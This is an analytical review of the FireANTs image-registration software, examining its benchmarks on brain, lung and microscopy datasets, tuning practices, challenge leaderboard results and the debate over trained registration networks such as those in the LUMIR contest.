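The chart summarising these results and those for LPBA40 and NLST makes it hard to judge the size of the lead. For each dataset, the group rescaled the scores so that leaving the images unaligned counts as 0 and the best method counts as 1. The best method therefore always reaches the rim of the chart, however small its lead. The article also plots the raw scores, which are better for comparing the methods.

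UltraCortex scans come from a magnet with a field several times stronger than that of an ordinary hospital scanner. The collection has 86 scans, but only 12 come with hand-drawn outlines of the grey and white matter in each hemisphere. All the networks ran out of memory at the full 0.6-millimetre resolution, so the group gave them 1-millimetre versions, which have less than a quarter as many voxels. The comparison fairly reflects what a user with the same hardware would face, but it doesn't show which method aligns a given image better, because the group didn't run FireANTs on the 1-millimetre versions too.

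Software, not a person, produced the macaque labels. A deep-learning program called nBEST isolated the cerebrum, and the group then divided it into tissue types automatically. The animals came from five research centres, so the test covers differences between scanners. Before the deformable stage, the group aligned every brain to that of the first animal in alphabetical order.

### Rats, mice and a trained network

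The rat atlas is an MRI scan and the mouse atlas is an average of microscope images, so brightness in one has no simple relation to brightness in the other. The group therefore used Anatomix, a network from other researchers that turns an image into features meant to be independent of how the image was made. FireANTs then aligned these features.

In this test, FireANTs depended on a trained model, although its solver was not trained. Jena and colleagues report that FireANTs performed significantly better than the other methods. They do not make clear whether ANTs and the networks also received the Anatomix features. If those methods used the raw images, Anatomix may account for much of FireANTs' lead. The experiment still shows that FireANTs can use such features without modification.

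This pair was awkward to score because the atlases have different labels, with 95 regions for the rat and more than 300 for the mouse. The group merged the mouse regions into 34 larger ones and measured the mutual information between the two sets of labels instead of between brightness values.

Mutual information ignores the names of the regions. If each atlas had just two regions of equal size, cortex and cerebellum, a perfect alignment would score one bit. An alignment that put all the rat's cortex on the mouse's cerebellum, and all its cerebellum on the mouse's cortex, would also score one bit, because each label would still determine the other. A smooth warp that starts from a sensible position won't swap whole organs, but it can match a region to its neighbour, and mutual information will penalise that less than a measure of overlap between corresponding regions would.

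The zebrafish test is weaker still. It aligns an atlas of six-day-old larvae with one of adult fish, whose brains are organised very differently. The group had no agreed alternative measure, so it scored the alignment by the mutual information of the images. This is close to scoring the solver on its own cost function, because a program that deforms the larval brain more aggressively to match brightness will tend to score higher whether or not the anatomy corresponds. The group calls these experiments preliminary.

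### How much tuning went into the results

According to the abstract, FireANTs works on this variety of images "without any domain-specific training or tuning". But Jena and colleagues also write that the best settings depend on the dataset, and they searched for good ones on both LPBA40 and EMPIRE10. Both statements can be true if the abstract means that untuned settings are good enough. One could test this by choosing one group of settings in advance and using it on every dataset.

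The larger search tested 640 combinations of settings on LPBA40 and took about 40 hours on eight graphics cards. Step sizes of 0.4 and above made little difference.

Of the combinations in the grid, 58.4 per cent reached a target overlap of at least 0.74, so a user who picks settings from it at random has a better than even chance of landing within 0.017 of the best score, 0.7565. A FireANTs run at 0.74 would still fall behind DARTEL's published average of 0.751 on these brains, if the two figures were strictly comparable.

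The group's estimate of 3.6 years for the same search with ANTs assumes eight jobs at once with eight threads each. It follows from the time of 227 seconds per pair on 32 threads:

1,560 pairs × 640 combinations = 998,400 registrations

227 s × 32/8 = 908 s per registration on eight threads

998,400 × 908 s / 8 jobs ≈ 113 million s ≈ 3.6 years

The eight jobs use 64 threads. Running 64 single-threaded jobs at once would take about as long, so the estimate holds even if ANTs gains little from extra threads. A university cluster with 1,024 threads would finish in under three months. That is still far too long for choosing three numbers, and in practice people tune ANTs by trying a few combinations on a few scans.

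FireANTs' 40-hour search averages about 1.2 seconds per registration on each card. The first preprint also reports 40 hours, but it lists 7.0 seconds for aligning a single LPBA40 pair, so the search probably ran pairs in batches or used fewer rounds. The group also compared its search with HyperMorph, a network that learns to register images under a range of settings at once. It reported that trying every combination with FireANTs took less than a quarter as much processor time.

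### Tuning and testing on the same pairs

The LPBA40 results in the main comparison cover the same 1,560 pairs as the search. Jena and colleagues don't describe a separate set of brains for testing. They probably used the winning combination for the comparison, in which case FireANTs' score on LPBA40 is the best of 640 attempts on the test images.

The inflation from this is probably very small. Three settings are too few to fit the peculiarities of 40 brains closely, and the score changes gradually from one combination to the next. The group could have checked with little extra work by choosing the settings on 20 of the brains and scoring them on the other 20, since the search had already registered all 380 pairs in each half.

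The comparison with ANTs is a bigger concern. FireANTs ran on LPBA40 with 640 combinations of settings, while ANTs ran once in its recommended configuration. More than 40 per cent of the FireANTs combinations scored below 0.74, so settings can evidently change the result by more than 0.016, and nobody knows how much ANTs would gain from a similar search. FireANTs is fast enough for its users to run such a search, and ANTs arguably isn't. That is a good reason to prefer FireANTs in practice, but it doesn't establish that the algorithm itself is more accurate.

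The group reports no search on IBSR18, CUMC12 or MGH10, so the results on those collections are better evidence. FireANTs has its clearest lead over ANTs on two of the three.

On EMPIRE10, the group tried 456 combinations of the two smoothing widths in 12.4 hours and chose among them by the Dice overlap of the lung masks, which mark only the outline of each lung. It estimates that the same search would take 296 days with ANTs and 345 with DARTEL. Both estimates follow from those programs' average times per pair if the search covered 20 pairs, and FireANTs' 12.4 hours is also consistent with 20 pairs. The challenge has 30 pairs, so at least some of its test scans seem to have played no part in the tuning.

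Many combinations of settings gave a mask overlap of 0.96 or more. This is only weak evidence of how much the settings matter, because a warp can match the outline of the lung while misplacing the airways and vessels inside it. Because mask overlap doesn't measure alignment inside the lung, the search also could not tailor the settings directly to the landmarks and lung fissures that the organisers use to score entries.

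### What overlap scores can miss

In 2012 the imaging researcher Torsten Rohlfing showed that a registration program can score highly while aligning images badly. He wrote a deliberately useless program that ranks the voxels of each image by brightness, then matches voxels of equal rank. The resulting map scrambles the anatomy completely, but it places bright tissue on bright tissue and dark on dark, so the program scored extremely well on image similarity and on the overlap of tissue types. Of the measures he tested, only the overlap of small, localised regions reliably revealed the poor alignment.

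By this standard, Klein's collections, with 56 to 128 regions per brain, provide the strongest evidence among the overlap results. The macaque and UltraCortex scores measure the overlap of tissue types, a test that Rohlfing's program could pass, and the zebrafish score is a form of image similarity. The dataset that supplies more than four fifths of all the pairs therefore has one of the least demanding scores.

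FireANTs could not produce anything like Rohlfing's map, because its warps are smooth and keep neighbouring tissue together. A smooth warp can still slide tissue along the cortex, the folded sheet of grey matter on the brain's surface. If it moves everything 3 millimetres too far along the sheet, grey matter still covers grey matter, so the tissue overlap stays close to 1. The same 3-millimetre error gives a labelled region 40 millimetres long a score of 0.925, because 37 millimetres still overlap its counterpart, and gives a region 15 millimetres long a score of 0.80.

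The labels in OASIS and PRIME-DE were drawn by software, which adds another difficulty because the software also relies partly on brightness. If it puts a boundary in the wrong place in both scans, a solver that matches their brightness will reproduce the mistake, and its score will be higher for it. *Deep Implicit Optimization enables Robust Learnable Features for Deformable Image Registration* argues that scores on unseen, hand-drawn labels matter most for clinical use, because networks can more easily learn to match automatic ones.

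FireANTs' result on the NLST lungs is encouraging because landmarks measure correspondence more directly. However, software chose the keypoints in places where the image has distinctive detail. Brightness guides a solver best in those places, so the score may understate the error in more uniform parts of the lung.

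## Results scored by outside organisers

In the comparisons so far, the Penn group ran the programs itself, on images whose labels it already had. The group has also entered FireANTs in two public challenges, EMPIRE10 (lung CT scans) and RnR-ExM (microscope images). Teams align the images with their own software and upload the warps, which the organisers score against landmarks or labels they have never released.

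A team therefore can't choose its settings by checking them against the answers, as the Penn group could on LPBA40. The comparison with rival programs is also fairer, because each program's own experts choose its settings. The organisers of EMPIRE10 warn that many registration programs take expert knowledge to configure, so a group that runs someone else's software may get poor results because it configured the software badly.

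### Thirty pairs of lungs

EMPIRE10 opened in 2010 and has 30 pairs of chest CT scans, each pair from one subject. Some pairs show a full breath in and a full breath out, and others show the same phase of breathing on two occasions. There are also pairs with and without contrast dye, pairs from scans that follow the lungs through a breathing cycle, and pairs in which one scan is an artificially warped copy of the other, so the true displacement is known exactly.

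A few of the subjects are sheep. Researchers controlled the animals' breathing and implanted metal markers in their lungs as landmarks. An algorithm then painted over the markers in the scans, because otherwise a program could have aligned the lungs by matching the bright metal.

Participants get the scans and a mask of each lung, but not the landmarks or the fissures, the thin boundaries between the lobes of a lung. The organisers calculate four scores:

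- **Lung boundaries:** the percentage of checked points that the warp moves from inside the lung to outside it, or the reverse.
- **Fissures:** the percentage of points near a fissure that end up on the wrong side of it.
- **Landmarks:** the average distance between matching points, in millimetres.
- **Folds:** the percentage of checked points in the lung where the warp has a fold.

*Adaptive Riemannian Optimization for Multi-Scale Diffeomorphic Matching* reports the last three scores for FireANTs but not the one for lung boundaries. FireANTs probably had little room to improve on ANTs there, since ANTs' average error was only 0.0007 per cent.

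### Fissures

FireANTs had the lowest overall fissure error of any entry in the Penn group's comparison. These are the averages over all 30 pairs:

| Entry | Overall | Left lung | Right lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireANTs | 0.0227% | 0.0185% | 0.0254% |
| MRF Correspondence Fields | 0.0485% | 0.0824% | 0.0211% |
| ANTs | 0.0747% | 0.0249% | 0.1016% |
| DARTEL | 0.4400% | 0.4411% | 0.4164% |

Jena and colleagues write that FireANTs performed five times better than ANTs, but their table gives a ratio of 3.3 overall, 1.3 for the left lung and 4.0 for the right.

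Most of ANTs' fissure error in EMPIRE10 comes from one pair of scans. *Results for picsl_gsyn*, the page for the ANTs entry, lists an error of 1.43 per cent for pair 28 and none for 16 of the 30 pairs. Across all 30 pairs, the errors add up to 2.24 percentage points for ANTs and 0.68 for FireANTs, a gap of 1.56. FireANTs' error on pair 28 can't be more than its total of 0.68, so that pair accounts for between 0.75 and 1.43 points of the gap, or roughly half to nine tenths of FireANTs' lead.

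FireANTs put about one checked point in 4,400 on the wrong side of a fissure, and ANTs one in 1,300. Someone measuring how much air each lobe takes in would be unlikely to notice the difference for most patients. It could matter more in cases like pair 28, where ANTs misplaced 2.2 per cent of the points in the right lung. The score can't detect tissue that slides along a fissure, because that tissue stays on the correct side.

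### Landmarks

The Penn group shows FireANTs' landmark distances only as a box plot, without numbers. The organisers publish exact figures for the two older entries, in millimetres:

| Entry | Upper lung | Lower lung | All landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTs | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DARTEL | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.21 |

According to the journal article, FireANTs had a lower median and a narrower spread than both in "five out of six subregions". The challenge divides the lung into two regions, upper and lower, so the other four "subregions" are presumably the distances along each of the three axes and the overall average, which the organisers list in the same table. In the preprint, the group describes FireANTs' results more modestly, as at least on a par with ANTs' and slightly better on average.

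A slight improvement on 0.67 millimetres doesn't matter for most purposes, since that is already about the width of a voxel in a typical chest scan. The largest errors matter more in practice. ANTs misplaced one landmark in pair 10 by 18.5 millimetres, and its largest error in each pair averaged 6.1 millimetres. A method that avoided such errors would be a real advance, but the Penn group doesn't report FireANTs' largest errors.

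The group also writes that FireANTs had the lowest landmark errors among the top ten methods, but the table it cites contains fissure errors. The best average landmark distance in EMPIRE10's *Results* is 0.60 millimetres, from an entry called cms. The published figures don't show whether FireANTs beat it.

The EMPIRE10 results also show how much ANTs' accuracy can depend on its settings. Besides the entry in the table, the leaderboard has one called "ants_registration_gaussian_syn", which, judging by its name, also uses SyN, the ANTs algorithm. Its fissure error was 0.41 per cent and its landmark distance 1.05 millimetres. The two SyN entries differ more from each other than the better one differs from FireANTs. This makes it more likely that unsuitable settings explain part of ANTs' large error on the NLST scans, where the Penn group ran ANTs.

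### Folds

FireANTs produced no folds on EMPIRE10. The Penn group reports folds at 0.0088 per cent of points with ANTs and 3.07 per cent with DARTEL. Both figures appear to be a hundred times too high, and they are for each program's worst pair of scans.

| Entry | Penn group's figure | Worst pair, from the organisers | Average, from the organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTEL | 3.07% | 0.0307% | 0.0034% |
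| ANTs | 0.0088% | 0.000088% | 0.0000029% |
| FireANTs | 0% | – | – |

The Penn group probably mistook the organisers' percentages for fractions and multiplied them by 100. The worst pair has a fold score of 0.030681 in EMPIRE10's *Results for picsl_exp*, the page for the DARTEL entry, and 3.0681 in the group's table. The organisers state on the page that the scores are percentages, and four other entries on the leaderboard have average fold scores above 1, which would be impossible for fractions.

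With the correct figures, FireANTs has practically no advantage over ANTs on folds. ANTs produced folds in only one of the 30 pairs, at fewer than one point in a million. Eleven leaderboard entries, including the one in EMPIRE10's *Results for asclepios1*, share the fold ranking of an entry without any folds. One of them has an average landmark error of 3.49 millimetres, so a warp can be free of folds and still match the anatomy badly.

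DARTEL folded more often than ANTs, as the Penn group's argument about velocity fields predicts, but at about 34 points in a million on average. The group's statement that DARTEL did worse than ANTs "across all metrics by three orders of magnitude" is true only of folds. DARTEL's fissure error was six times ANTs' and its landmark error less than twice as large. The DARTEL entry may not be Ashburner's own program. Its name and the ANTs entry's name both include "picsl", which matches the initials of Gee's laboratory at Penn, the Penn Image Computing and Science Laboratory. The laboratory probably wrote or configured both programs to which it now compares FireANTs.

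### Repeated and late entries

Hidden answers fully prevent tuning only when each team gets one attempt, but EMPIRE10's organisers let teams resubmit "as often as you wish". The results page gives separate scores for each pair and each part of the lung, so a team can learn a good deal about the hidden answers by changing a setting and resubmitting. Each new submission overwrites the last, and nobody outside the team can see how many attempts it made. Nothing suggests that the Penn group tuned its settings this way, and it says it chose its smoothing settings by the overlap of the lung masks, which every participant has.

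Teams can also adapt a method to the scoring rules without seeing the answers. *Estimation of Large Motion in Lung CT by Integrating Regularized Keypoint Correspondences* (2018) describes an entry that ranked first in September 2016, with a landmark distance of 0.63 millimetres. For the challenge, its developers gave lung boundaries ten times their usual weight, because boundaries count heavily in the ranking.

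Late entrants can also learn from earlier teams, because every team must describe its method and settings in enough detail for others to follow. FireANTs entered more than a decade after the challenge began, with newer hardware and with ANTs' settings available for comparison. However, later entrants face a stricter rule. Since 2019 the organisers have accepted only fully automatic methods, whereas earlier teams could adjust settings by hand for individual image pairs if they declared it.

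FireANTs was not among the 44 entries on the public leaderboard in July 2026. The organisers had last updated the leaderboard on 1 February 2021. The Penn group says it took FireANTs' scores from the challenge's evaluation server, but readers can't look them up pair by pair as they can for ANTs.

FireANTs also has no official overall rank. The organisers rank the entries on each of the four scores for every pair, then average the ranks. ANTs is second, with an average rank of 11.04 against 11.03 for the leader. MRF Correspondence Fields, the runner-up to FireANTs on fissures, is only 19th because it did poorly on lung boundaries and folds. A lead on fissures alone therefore doesn't establish that FireANTs would rank near the top overall, though it might well do so.

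### Mouse cortex in a swollen gel

The Robust Non-rigid Registration Challenge for Expansion Microscopy (RnR-ExM) began as a contest for ISBI 2023, a biomedical imaging conference. Expansion microscopy reveals details too small for an ordinary microscope by enlarging the tissue itself. The organisers told Computer Vision News (2023) that laboratories embed a sample in a gel that swells, as a nappy does when wet.

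To see many kinds of molecule in one sample, a laboratory stains and images it several times, sometimes over several days. Between rounds, the gel holding the sample can stretch or bend, the stain fades and the images get noisier. The laboratory therefore images the same target in every round to work out how the sample has deformed. If the alignment is wrong, molecules that are side by side in the tissue will appear in different places.

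The challenge has images of zebrafish brain, whole *C. elegans* worms and mouse cortex. The Penn group entered the mouse task, the only one in which the deformation is more than a simple shift or rotation. Each volume has 2048 × 2048 × 81 voxels, or about a third of a millimetre wide and 0.03 millimetres thick at the stated spacing. Jena and colleagues aligned the volumes at full resolution, first with an affine stage and then a deformable one. They report that other methods either split such volumes into separate blocks or shrink them heavily.

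FireANTs reached a Dice overlap of 0.9205 ± 0.0100, and the best entry from another team reached 0.9169 ± 0.0441. The difference is 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.36 of a percentage point. The group describes this as "a 0.361 improvement in Dice score", which is correct only if the figure is read as percentage points.

Only three test volumes decide the ranking, according to the RnR-ExM submission instructions. If the standard deviations describe the spread over these three volumes, the other team must have scored at least 0.942 on its best volume, while FireANTs can't have scored above 0.935 on any. The other team's scores could have been 0.948, 0.948 and 0.855, for example, in which case it would have beaten FireANTs on two volumes and lost first place because of the third. FireANTs won by being consistent, which is valuable in a laboratory that processes many samples, but three volumes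 are too few to show how often either method would fail.

The Penn group reports that Bigstream, a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, won the original contest using only an affine alignment, which can't follow the bending of the gel. Its average Dice score was only about 0.006 below FireANTs', even though the affine stage pushed some slices out of the image and misaligned one of the three volumes. The Dice score in this challenge evidently depends far more on the overall position of the tissue than on the fine deformation. The Penn group's pictures show FireANTs matching the thickness of the cortex better than Bigstream, which is closer to what the challenge was meant to test, but the group chose those pictures itself.

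FireANTs' two leading entries hold first and second place, with another team third. Both entries date from August 2023, after the conference, so they were not part of the original contest. RnR-ExM's *ISBI 2023 Leaderboards* explains that, for the contest, the organisers also published a ranking of only each team's best entry, so that a team couldn't fill several places with variants of one method.

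The Penn group reported that FireANTs ranked first as of 15 March 2024 and again as of 4 March 2026, with the same margins over the third and fifth entries. The top of the leaderboard apparently didn't change in those two years, and FireANTs kept its lead mostly against methods from 2023.

FireANTs also appears in published results from LUMIR, a brain-registration contest in the Learn2Reg series, where many of the other methods are trained networks.

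## The dispute over trained neural networks

Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on thousands of scans aligns a new pair better than a solver that starts from scratch, and whether any advantage holds for kinds of image the network has never seen. The Penn group has argued for solvers since 2024. The strongest evidence for networks comes from the organisers of LUMIR, who ran FireANTs as a baseline.

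### What a network can learn without labels

In *Deep Learning in Medical Image Registration: Magic or Mirage?* (2024), Jena, Sethi and colleagues argue that training without labels does not make a network better at aligning anatomy. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Most networks train on the same cost C that solvers minimise, but training reaches the warp φ only through the network's weights θ. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is

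∂C/∂θ = (∂C/∂φ)(∂φ/∂θ).

The first factor describes how the warp affects the mismatch between the images, and it is the same for both kinds of method. The second depends on the network's design. The group reasons that a new design is unlikely to add information about anatomy, because the network learns about the match only through the first factor.

Matching brightness aligns anatomy only to the extent that brightness distinguishes one region from another. Neighbouring regions of cortex look equally grey, so matching brightness doesn't align the border between them. The group measured the mutual information between a voxel's brightness and its label in four collections of brain scans. This measure had a correlation of 0.886 with the Dice overlap that ANTs achieved. Brightness may not explain the whole correlation, because the collections also have different labelling schemes and small regions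 lower the Dice overlap regardless of brightness.

The argument also has a gap, because a solver and a network can receive the same signal and still produce different warps when many warps match the brightness almost equally well. A network uses the same weights for every training pair, which may steer it towards deformations that suit brains in general. It can also use the shape and position of a structure, which can't be determined from the brightness of a single voxel.

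The group trained or obtained five networks and compared them on OASIS with five solvers, including FireANTs. It used 364 scans for training and 50 for validation. Trained without labels, the best network, TransMorph, did about as well as the best solver, Greedy (p = 0.161). This Greedy is a separate program from the FireANTs version of the same name. In most other pairings the solver was significantly better. The networks did no better on their own training scans than on new ones, which supports the group's argument.

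Earlier papers had reported that networks clearly outperformed solvers, which Jena and colleagues attribute to poor solver settings. In their tests, ANTs reached an average Dice overlap of 0.787, whereas five papers on networks had reported between 0.680 and 0.749 for it, though not necessarily on the same scans. But LapIRN, a network, scored 0.788 in their tests, compared with 0.808 in its developers' paper. The higher score would have put it ahead of both ANTs and Log Demons.

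The result changed when training also rewarded overlap between labelled structures. TransMorph then reached 0.855, and another network, LKU-Net, reached 0.904. Labels depend on shape, position and the habits of whoever drew them, and a network can learn all of these from examples.

This advantage did not carry over to other collections. The group ran the OASIS-trained networks on CUMC12, LPBA40, MGH10 and IBSR18, where FireANTs, ANTs, Greedy and NiftyReg consistently did better. Networks trained with labels did not do significantly better than those trained without them. The group shows these scores as box plots, so the size of the gap is hard to state. It advised choosing a network only when a large labelled dataset is available and the new scans are of the same kind as those in the dataset.

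### LUMIR and its 3,384 training scans

LUMIR stands for Large-scale Unsupervised Brain MRI Image Registration. *Learn2Reg 2024* (2025), the overview of that year's Learn2Reg challenges, refers readers to *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* for the full analysis. The organisers supplied 3,384 T1-weighted brain scans for training, about nine times as many as the Penn group had used. The wider collection came from more than 60 imaging centres. The organisers left out labels because a network trained on them can improve label overlap while making the warp less smooth and plausible.

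The test set had another 590 scans. A program called SLANT labelled 133 structures in 460 of them, and people marked 32 landmarks in each of the other 130. Eleven teams reached this stage, ten of them using neural networks. The organisers added ten established methods as baselines and thanked Jena, among others, for guidance on setting up several of them.

| Method | Kind | Rank | Dice overlap | Landmark error (mm) |
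|---|---|---|---|---|
| honkamj | Network | 1 | 0.785 | 3.088 |
| MadeForLife | Network | 2 | 0.778 | 3.071 |
| VFA | Network | 4 | 0.777 | 3.138 |
| uniGradICON, refined on each pair | Network and solver | 9 | 0.760 | 3.135 |
| FireANTs, one-directional | Solver | 12 | 0.752 | 3.152 |
| VROC | Solver | 13 | 0.760 | 3.225 |
| uniGradICON, single pass | Network | 14 | 0.742 | 3.240 |
| FireANTs, symmetric | Solver | 16 | 0.749 | 3.174 |
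| ANTs | Solver | 20 | 0.703 | 3.484 |
| VoxelMorph | Network | 21 | 0.714 | 3.528 |
| No deformable alignment | – | 22 | 0.555 | 4.384 |

Trained networks took the first ten places. Every team measured mismatch by cross-correlation, as FireANTs did, and none had labels to train on. If the Penn group's 2024 argument were right, the networks should have had no advantage. But the winner beat FireANTs by 0.033 in Dice overlap, which is good evidence that training on enough scans helps even without labels.

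Tuning may account for part of the networks' lead. Before the final test, teams could submit warps for a separate validation set and use their leaderboard scores to guide their designs. The team behind VROC, the only pure solver among the entries, used the leaderboard heavily, with 50 successful submissions by August 2025, but VROC still fell well short of the best networks.

The winner's lead almost disappears when accuracy is measured with landmarks. Its average error was 0.064 millimetres smaller than that of FireANTs, on scans with one-millimetre voxels. The 32 landmarks can't cover a whole brain, but they don't depend on labelling software.

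The organisers found no folded volume in any of their tests of the one-directional version of FireANTs. This is stronger evidence than the Penn group's own voxel checks, because the organisers measured the volume directly, which avoids the errors of central differences. The winning network folded about 0.0025 per cent of the brain on the main test, or 48 cubic millimetres, which is negligible for most purposes.

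The symmetric version did less well in a test of consistency. The organisers registered scans to an atlas, then swapped the roles of the images and ran each method again. The two maps from FireANTs, which should ideally be inverses, disagreed by 0.608 millimetres on average, compared with 0.190 for ANTs and 0.049 for the winning network. When both maps came from a single FireANTs run, the disagreement was 0.098 millimetres. The organisers attribute the difference to the solver's sensitivity to its starting point. Researchers who use the symmetric version to measure shrinkage therefore have reason to check how much their results depend on the order of the scans.

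### Other scanners, contrasts and species

The organisers also ran the trained networks, without retraining, on images unlike the training scans, which is called a zero-shot test. These included brain scans of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, patients with Alzheimer's disease and macaques, as well as scans taken at 9.4 tesla. Others had different MRI contrasts, which are scanner settings that change which tissues look bright. T2, T2\* and FLAIR scans, for instance, show some kinds of damage more clearly than T1 scans do.

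In one version of their paper, the organisers say that networks trained only on healthy T1 brains "performed exceptionally well" across contrasts, resolutions, diseases and species. Their tables support this for human T1 scans. When aligning one person's brain with another's, the best network led FireANTs by about 0.03 in Dice overlap in each collection, similar to the lead on the main test.

With other contrasts, all but one method became less accurate and the ranking changed. MadeForLife still led, but its margin over FireANTs was only 0.012 on T2 scans, 0.015 on T2\* and 0.021 on FLAIR. The overall winner, honkamj, fell to seventh place on T2\*. On macaques, FireANTs came second with a Dice overlap of 0.775, just behind MadeForLife's 0.777, while VFA came last with 0.692.

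The organisers had prepared all these images the same way as the training scans, resampling them to one-millimetre voxels and cropping them to the same size. In a later version of the paper, they write that the networks' results depend on this preparation and do not show universal robustness. They also expect much worse results when a network aligns two different contrasts, such as a T1 scan with a T2 scan, which LUMIR did not test in 2024.

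### The Penn group's re-evaluation

In *The LUMirage* (2025), Jena, Chaudhari and Gee tested the zero-shot claim themselves. The final version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the conference Medical Imaging with Deep Learning. Its subtitle describes it as "an independent evaluation", and it is independent of LUMIR's organisers, but its three authors also wrote FireANTs.

The organisers have their own interests. The paper's authors include members of the winning teams, as well as Junyu Chen and Yong Du, who helped build TransMorph, one of the baselines.

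The Penn group compared both versions of FireANTs with only one network, VFA, and did not test honkamj or MadeForLife, which had done better in LUMIR. The table compares the average Dice overlaps that the two groups reported for VFA and one-directional FireANTs.

| Images | VFA, LUMIR | FireANTs, LUMIR | VFA, Penn | FireANTs, Penn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.777 | 0.752 | 0.595 | 0.729 |
| T2 | 0.705 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.796 |
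| T2\* | 0.642 | 0.649 | 0.607 | 0.701 |
| FLAIR | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| 9.4 tesla, at 1 mm | 0.741 | 0.712 | 0.633 | 0.768 |
| Macaque | 0.692 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.829 |

Only the T1 row uses the same labelling program, SLANT, in both evaluations. In the other rows, the Penn group used different labels, so the two groups' scores can't be compared directly.

The T1 scores suggest a problem with how VFA ran at Penn. Both groups took these scans from the same US National Institute of Mental Health collection. FireANTs scored 0.023 lower at Penn than in LUMIR, but VFA scored 0.182 lower. Jena and colleagues can only speculate that scan preparation and the label resampling method caused the difference. Changing the resampling method alone lowered VFA's score by about 0.10, three times the LUMIR winner's lead over FireANTs.

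VFA did much better with coarser labels from another program, SynthSeg. Its median on T1 scans was then higher than that of FireANTs (0.858 against 0.838), but its average was lower (0.823 against 0.836) because it failed badly on some pairs.

The group also found that VFA became markedly less accurate when the scans were larger than its training images. It had been trained on images of 192 × 160 × 224 voxels, and the new scans had 208 × 256 × 256, so the group cropped the extra border for the main tests. Changing the orientation of the images made no significant difference. A solver accepts either size, but a hospital or laboratory using VFA could easily give it mismatched scans if it doesn't know how the developers prepared their training scans.

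Both evaluations found a larger drop on new contrasts for VFA than for FireANTs. With SynthSeg labels, VFA fell from 0.823 on T1 scans to 0.552 on T2, while FireANTs fell from 0.836 to 0.796. In LUMIR, VFA lost 0.072 and FireANTs lost 0.029. The Penn group says that VFA beat the solvers on new contrasts in LUMIR, but in the organisers' tables VFA's Dice overlap on those scans is never higher than that of FireANTs.

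The abstract gives the loss as a Cohen's d of 0.7 to 1.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of spread, and the group treats anything above 0.2 as practically important. The group also reports a d of 1.016 for deep brain structures in macaques, where FireANTs led by only 0.006 and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.16. The group must have divided by the spread of the differences within each pair of images, which is much smaller. Calculated this way, d measures how consistent a lead is, so even the tiny lead on macaques produces a high d. The loss on T2 scans, however, is large by any measure.

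In the macaque test, the Penn group treated VFA more fairly than the LUMIR organisers had. The organisers aligned the macaque scans to a human template, which the group considers questionable. When the group aligned them to another macaque instead, VFA performed nearly as well as FireANTs.

In the 9.4-tesla test, the group ran both methods at one millimetre, a comparison missing from the FireANTs article. FireANTs's Dice overlap was 0.135 higher than VFA's, and it rose by another 0.016 at the full 0.6 millimetres. For pairs that mixed two types of scan, FireANTs used features designed for such cases, while VFA had only the raw brightness. But VFA also trailed by at least 0.13 when both scans were of the same type. The organisers, using SLANT labels, had found VFA ahead on this collection. The Penn group considers SLANT unreliable on these scans and used the hand-drawn outlines, which are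 better evidence but cover only 12 people.

The organisers do not appear to have published a direct reply. In the later version of their paper, they respond to criticism of automatic labels by arguing that errors repeated across all images still allow a fair comparison, and that the landmarks provide a separate check. They also accept that networks may fail on scans prepared differently. It remains unclear how the best networks compare with solvers on new contrasts when the preparation suits both. *The LUMirage* can't settle this with results from one network that already performed poorly on T1 scans.

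### General-purpose networks and refinement

Some developers try to make networks handle unfamiliar images better by training them on a wider variety. According to *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026), a review, uniGradICON was trained on a dozen public datasets covering various parts of the body. Different organs usually need different amounts of smoothing, which makes it harder to train one network for all of them, so uniGradICON uses a penalty that requires much less adjustment. The network estimates a map in each direction and composes the two, and the penalty applies where the slopes of the result differ from those of the identity map. This encourages maps that can be inverted without specifying how stiff the tissue should be.

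uniGradICON had not trained on LUMIR's data, and in a single pass it scored slightly below FireANTs. The organisers then refined it by continuing to adjust its weights for 50 rounds on each new pair. This needs no labels, because the program uses the same cost as in training. The refined version rose from 14th place to ninth and overtook FireANTs. It also had the higher Dice overlap on T1 and T2 scans from the mental health institute, but not on T2\*, FLAIR or macaques. On the NLST lungs, FireANTs had the smaller error.

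However, refinement increased uniGradICON's average time per image pair on an ordinary processor from 17 seconds to 1,266, compared with 61 seconds for one-directional FireANTs.

*Improving Instance Optimization in Deformable Image Registration with Gradient Projection* (2024) describes a way to make refinement more effective. The gradients of the mismatch and of the regularizer often conflict, so a step that improves one term can worsen the other. In each round, the program checks for a conflict and removes the opposing part of one gradient. For example, if the two gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), it replaces the second with (0, 1), which no longer opposes the first. DutchMasters, a LUMIR entry based on this idea, came seventh on the main test but first in four of the zero-shot tests.

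Another approach is to stop the network from relying on how T1 scans look. For the next edition of LUMIR, Learn2Reg (2025) kept the same training scans but put more weight on unfamiliar contrasts, high-field scans and diseased brains. The organisers announced in Learn2Reg's *Update on Multi-Modal Task Evaluation* that they would not reveal the exact combinations of contrasts in advance. SIG-BIR's *1st Place LUMIR Learn2Reg 2025* (2025), an award notice from a group of registration researchers, names a team led by Hengjie Liu as the winner. The team had randomised the brightness of T1 scans during training, so the network had to learn from shapes. The Penn group's results for VFA don't show how well such a network performs on new contrasts.

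### Learning the features, solving for the warp

A network can also learn which features to match, while a solver computes the warp. The review mentions DINO-Reg, which compares medical images using features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The Penn group's *Deep Implicit Optimization enables Robust Learnable Features for Deformable Image Registration* (*Medical Image Analysis*, 2025) describes a system that learns features specifically for registration.

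During training, a solver aligns the features that the network produces, and the program measures how well the labelled structures overlap under the resulting warp. To improve the network, the program has to calculate how a small change in the features would have changed the warp. It could do this by retracing every round of the solver, but it would have to store all the intermediate results.

Implicit differentiation needs only the final warp. The solver stops at a warp φ\* where the cost has no slope:

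∂C/∂φ (φ\*, F) = 0,

where F stands for the features. If F changes by a small amount dF, the warp has to move by some dφ\* that keeps the slope at zero. This gives

H dφ\* + B dF = 0, and therefore dφ\* = −H⁻¹B dF.

H is the Hessian of the cost with respect to the warp, and B describes how the slope changes with the features.

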